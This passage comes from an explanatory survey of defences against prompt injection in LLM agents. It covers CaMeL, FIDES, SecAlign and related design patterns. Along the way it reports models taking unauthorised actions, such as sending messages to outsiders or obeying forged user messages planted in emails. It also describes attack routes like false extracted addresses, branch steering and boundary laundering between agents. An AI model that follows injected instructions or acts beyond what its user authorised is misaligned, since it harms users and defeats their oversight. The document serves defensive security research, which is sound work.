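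They compare these failures with earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating the strongest possible attack on the current model at every training step did help. *SecAlign* explains that this is difficult for language models because a single GCG attack takes more than 30 minutes, which is too long to repeat for thousands of training examples.

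The revised *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that adaptive attacks can defeat its model. In its own tests, GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version and 98.1% of the time against the undefended model.

### Commercial models and the attacker's cost

Chen and colleagues also ran fixed attacks on commercial models, with the injected text in a tool's output. AgentDojo's injected tasks are harmful actions, whereas SEP is the set of harmless probes from Zverev and colleagues, which the researchers combined with six attack techniques:

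| Model | AgentDojo | SEP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 74.6% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 4.0% |

GPT-5 almost never carried out AgentDojo's harmful tasks, but it followed more than half of the harmless instructions. It may have learned to recognise suspicious actions rather than to ignore instructions in data. That would do little to protect the review program from the restaurant owner's request for praise. The commercial products may also include defences outside the model, so the table compares products more than training methods.

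People who can keep trying do better than fixed attacks. Gray Swan, a company that runs security contests, invited participants to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports more than 272,000 attempts by 464 people, an average of about 21,000 per model. Every model failed at least once. A model that fails only once in 5,000 attempts would probably fail at least once in 21,000, so this result is compatible with a very low success rate per attempt.

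Defenders can reply that a lower success rate still forces attackers to make more attempts. If independent attempts succeed 50% of the time, an attacker needs two on average, and at 2% the average is 50. In LLMail-Inject, for example, successful teams needed more than five times as many submissions on average to beat the LLM judge as to beat the text classifier. *SecAlign* adds that real attackers usually lack the access to the model's internals that its strongest tests assumed. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

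This argument is strongest when the attacker has to practise on the target. Meta has published the weights of its SecAlign models, so anyone can run a copy, search for an injection in private and send only the version that works. With a commercial assistant, an attacker can often practise on their own account. In either case, the attacker may need more computing time because of the defence, but the victim receives only one email.

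## Separating instructions from data outside the model: CaMeL

StruQ and SecAlign rely on the model itself to ignore injected instructions, so an attacker can keep revising a text until the model follows it. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that any model that reads untrusted text may obey it, and uses ordinary software around the model to limit what an injection can do. Under this design, injected text can't add an action to an agent's plan, but it can still falsify the information that the plan uses.

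### Willison's two models

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in April 2023. The pattern divides an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside content. The quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name. The privileged model never reads the summary but can use that name to have the software display it.

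CaMeL's authors found a flaw in this pattern, which they illustrate with a simple request. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The assistant needs to take five steps:

1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Extract the name of the document.
3. Extract Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
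5. Send it to that address.

This plan's control flow is which steps run and in what order. Its data flow is how values move between steps, such as the address that goes from step 3 to step 5.

Suppose an attacker adds an injection to the notes. If one model did all the work, the injection could add a sixth step, such as forwarding the user's mailbox. The dual LLM pattern protects the control flow from this, because the privileged model chose the steps without seeing the notes and the quarantined model has no tools. But it doesn't protect the data flow, so the injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in step 3. The assistant then carries out the five steps the user wanted and sends the document to the attacker.

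### How CaMeL handles the request

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```
notes = find_latest_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
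```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The program can also require each answer from the quarantined model to have a certain format. For example, the third line could accept only an email address.

The interpreter gives every value a set of tags, called capabilities. *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), explains that these record where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). The interpreter also tracks which values the program computed from which others. The address came from the notes, so it is as untrustworthy as the notes.

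Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. A policy for sending documents might allow an email if the recipient is in the user's address book and already has permission to read the document. Otherwise, the assistant has to ask the user. The attacker's address fails this test, so the document isn't sent unless the user approves.

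The policy doesn't detect that the address is false. Bob's real address would come from the same notes and so have the same sources. It would pass only because Bob is in the address book and is allowed to read the document. If he were a new client, the user would have to approve his real address too. But the policy's decision doesn't depend on how the attacker phrased the injection, so a search for better wording, such as HouYi's, can't change it.

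The attacker could also supply a false document name. The policy would stop the email if the name belonged to a salary file that Bob may not read. But if it belonged to another document that he may read, the email would go out with the wrong attachment, because the policy checks whether Bob may read the document, not whether the user meant to send it.

Dividing the work can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model might run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the request but not the notes.

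### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. An agent has this property if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL achieves this by fixing the plan before the data arrives, much as a parameterised query fixes the command first.

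A plan can contain branches. For example, the program might send the document if the notes name one and otherwise ask Bob which he wants. An injection in the notes can't create a new branch, but it can affect which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. A developer therefore has to consider whether every branch would be acceptable if an attacker chose it.

Control-flow integrity doesn't require any policies. Protection against false addresses does, and it is only as good as the policies that someone has written.

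The guarantee also depends on what the designers treat as trusted. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools. A user who copies text from a malicious website into a request therefore passes it directly to the privileged model. Tool descriptions are another weak point because CaMeL's planner relies on them, and Sakib and colleagues found that injections in tool descriptions worked on many models. A developer who installs tools from outside suppliers has to check their descriptions.

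The interpreter also has to track every flow of information correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no proof that it does, and describes two ways private information could get past the tracking. It could leak through the fact that a program skipped a step, or through repeated attempts that CaMeL makes outside the interpreter. These gaps weaken the claim that CaMeL guarantees confidentiality, but they don't make it easy to attack, because an attacker who controls only the data would probably need the privileged model to write a program with a structure that allows the leak.

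Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that the labels account for all flows of information except what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers the labels and the interpreter, but someone still has to choose the right policy.

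### When one agent instructs another

Many systems now use an orchestrator, an agent that passes parts of a task to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, found that such a system can be vulnerable even if every agent uses CaMeL.

They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2 without policies. A user asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained an injected request to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

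The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary, which included the injection, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

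The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Tool outputs have to go into the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

They tested both designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacks under each design, again without policies:

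| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and the few that succeeded all used boundary laundering. But these were the benchmark's standard attacks, which GPT-5.5 resisted without any defence, so the low success rates don't show how often an attacker who deliberately exploited this gap would succeed. The job-applicant attack is better evidence that the gap matters, and multi-CaMeL closes it by design.

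### Task completion and cost

CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool outputs it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read an output before deciding how to use it. The developer must therefore describe the format of every tool's output in advance. Even with these descriptions, agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on task completion using 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate of all five models, by 21.6 percentage points on average. The average loss for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across the five models. On their version of AgentDojo, the loss was again substantial, though generally smaller for the strongest models.

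They describe the loss as comparatively modest in CaMeL's original AgentDojo tests, which used single agents. Part of the difference may come from the difficulty of coordinating several agents whose planners can't see one another's results.

None of these multi-agent tests included policies, which can lower the completion rate. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, though the exact size of the loss is uncertain because that environment has only 16 user tasks. Even so, a developer who wants protection against false addresses can't rely on completion rates measured without policies.

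CaMeL also used the most tokens of the several defences that *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

CaMeL can also be slow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses how companies might use the design, estimates that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails can take more than ten seconds. It suggests reusing plans for repeated requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary code when data already has a fixed format. In its internal tests, these changes reduced token use and waiting time by up to half. Injected instructions also can't make ordinary code return the wrong field.

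### FIDES: labels on an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's use of capabilities is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies similar controls without requiring a complete program in advance. Its agent chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does.

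Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and its permitted readers are only those who may read every part. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

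FIDES hides untrusted values from the planning model by storing them in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. If the planning model opens the variable itself, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy can then block consequential actions such as payments. Another policy stops private data from going to anyone who isn't on the data's list of permitted readers.

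Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, both running on GPT-4o. These are the completion rates for user tasks without an attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES without policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
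| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 61% | 50% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had policies. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provide the security, even on an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted values helps by keeping the conversation trusted for longer, so the agent can finish more tasks before a policy blocks it.

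FIDES had a larger advantage over the ordinary agent with a better planning model. When both had policies, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and 8 points more with GPT-4o.

The count of zero attacks excludes three that AgentDojo's automatic check recorded as successful against FIDES with policies, all in the Slack environment. Costa and colleagues removed them by hand. In general, they excluded attacks that a policy had in fact blocked, actions that their policies allowed, and attacks that only altered text. Someone who considers a false Slack message harmful might disagree with excluding attacks that only altered text.

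The researchers also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This makes the test reproducible, but the labels therefore covered every place the benchmark's attacks could enter. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will plant text.

FIDES tracks private data that the agent sends directly, but it does not control what an observer might learn from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing such leaks would restrict agents too much.

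### What untrusted text can still influence

CaMeL and FIDES are meant for agents with many different tasks. An application with a narrower purpose can use something simpler. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The patterns differ in how much influence they leave to an attacker, and the table compares them with FIDES:

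| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious user can choose any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside content | What goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
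| Map-reduce | A separate model call processes each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the content, and the planner handles the results by name | The extracted values, such as an address |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program before reading outside content | The extracted values and the choice of branch, within the limits of any policies |
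| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action that the request sets off, such as a database search |
| FIDES | Labels follow the data, and policies check each action | Any value or action that the policies allow |

The context minimisation pattern deals mainly with direct injection. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to give a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search for current offers, then deletes the customer's text so that the instruction is not in the model's input when it writes the quote.

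The restaurant review program could use the map-reduce pattern. A separate model call would read each of the twenty reviews and return only a rating from 1 to 5, and ordinary code would average the ratings. If the other nineteen reviews are all rated 2, an injection in the owner's planted review can raise that review's rating to 5, but the average only to 2.15. The owner could get the same result by posting ordinary false praise, so the injection gives him no advantage.

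But the user asked whether the restaurant suits a family dinner, which an average rating doesn't answer. If the program lets each model call return a paragraph instead of a number, it can give a better answer, but an injection can then reach the model that combines the paragraphs. Designs with stronger protection usually restrict the answer in a similar way. They are easiest to justify when the application needs only a number, a category or one of a few fixed actions.

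FIDES can make a similar compromise within a larger task. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails and add any proposed meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs only a yes or no answer about whether there is a proposal, which the quarantined model can return. An attacker can falsify this answer but can't put an instruction in it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, whose contents the attacker may also falsify. Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them.

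### False summaries, policies and approvals

Many useful tasks produce text that no policy can check. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails for a colleague, an injection in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. The agent then sends that summary to the right person through the right tool, so neither CaMeL nor FIDES detects a violation. A policy could forbid sending anything derived from untrusted emails, but then the agent couldn't do the task.

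A different problem arises when the plan depends on what the agent reads. Some AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. This is hard for software to distinguish from a prompt injection, since text in a file determines what the agent does with the user's money. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as depending on data in this or a similar way, compared with 5% of the office workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Completion rates on the workspace tasks alone would therefore overstate how practical these designs are for a bank.

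Protection within a single request may also fail later if the application stores outside text and treats it as trusted in a later turn.

Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't simply add more AI, but he was "deeply nervous" about ordinary users setting security policies. A company's administrators could write them instead, but they would still need to decide, for every tool, which sources are trustworthy and who may receive which data.

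CaMeL also checks its policies only while the program is running, one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL doesn't detect the mistake until the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. The policies can't easily express requirements about the whole run, such as that the agent must eventually close or escalate every incident.

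CaMeLoT checks the entire program against such requirements before calling any tool. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it shows that path to the privileged model, which can try to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. This works only if the user examines each request, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions tend to stop looking. In the example with Bob, an assistant that asks about every unfamiliar address would train its user to click "approve", and the user might then approve the attacker's address too. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Developers should therefore measure how often a policy requires approval as well as how many attacks it stops.

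### The contextual-integrity objection

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data is too narrow a goal for autonomous agents. In one example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether this is true, not on whether the email contains an instruction. A defence that stops the email from affecting the agent's actions at all will block genuine approvals along with false ones.

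Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose judging actions by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. These norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may flow. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to agents' actions in general. On this view, a prompt injection works by giving the agent a false picture of the context, such as a forged sender or a made-up approval.

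From this they derive an impossibility argument. Suppose an agent receives the refund email in two situations that look identical to it. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent must pay with the same probability p in both, so it refuses the real approval with probability 1 − p and pays the attacker with probability p. These error probabilities add up to 1, so an agent that stops 95% of such attacks also refuses 95% of the matching honest requests.

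The argument is sound, but it applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. If it can look up the approval in the finance department's records, the situations are no longer identical. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

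Their experiments show that models easily accept a false context. In one, the user asked an email assistant only for a summary, and an attacking model wrote emails to make the assistant send a reply. The original emails had succeeded 0.67% of the time. The attacking model could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three attempts, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common trick was a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as genuine. The same emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

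Detectors didn't help much. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one email claimed that someone had authorised the assistant to act. Two versions of the detector PromptGuard did about as well as chance at telling the two emails apart. This is partly unavoidable, because a classifier that receives only the email can't determine what the user has authorised.

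These results are strong evidence against detectors and against relying on a model's judgment, but much weaker evidence against CaMeL, which the researchers did not test. If a user asks CaMeL only for a summary, its program has no step that sends mail. The forged message would reach only the quarantined model, so it could distort the summary but not trigger a reply.

Another of their experiments even supports fixed limits on what an agent can do. A colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorised one but not the other, which was to send a message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of scenarios. An explicit instruction that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced this to 12%. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 34% to zero. A policy outside the model could block the message every time if it could recognise outside addresses.

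The objection is most convincing for tasks like the refund. A CaMeL program could pay if the email reports an approval, but an attacker could then trigger the payment with a false report. A policy could require approval from a trusted source, but an employee whose only evidence is a forwarded email would then have to wait. CaMeL doesn't remove this dilemma, but it lets the developer decide in advance which evidence is good enough, instead of leaving the decision to a model that processes the attacker's text.

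Other researchers still consider separation worthwhile. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that software outside the model has to enforce which instructions have authority, ideally with cryptographic proof of their origin. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is more cautious. It says that separation would probably prevent a large class of injections, but that false data could still corrupt the arguments of tool calls and strict separation may be too restrictive for many tasks.

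Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's position is closer to CaMeL's than their paper's title suggests. They accept that separating instructions from data is justified for simple uses, and recommend that a layer outside the model verify claims while the model reasons about the context. CaMeL's interpreter could be part of such a layer, since it already records where each claim came from.

### From prototypes to products

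The results for CaMeL, FIDES and their extensions come from research prototypes tested on benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how well such designs work for ordinary customers. Microsoft has published a tutorial with code for developers who want to try FIDES. The deterministic protections that Microsoft described for its own products in July 2025 are narrower. They block particular routes through which data could leak, but don't require the assistant to settle on a plan before it reads anything.

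A vendor can block a type of link without changing how the assistant answers questions. CaMeL needs a description of every tool's output, a policy for every sensitive action and more computing for each request. A general-purpose assistant would need these descriptions and policies for every service its users connect. A company that builds an agent for one job, with a few tools and a known set of recipients, has far fewer policies to write.
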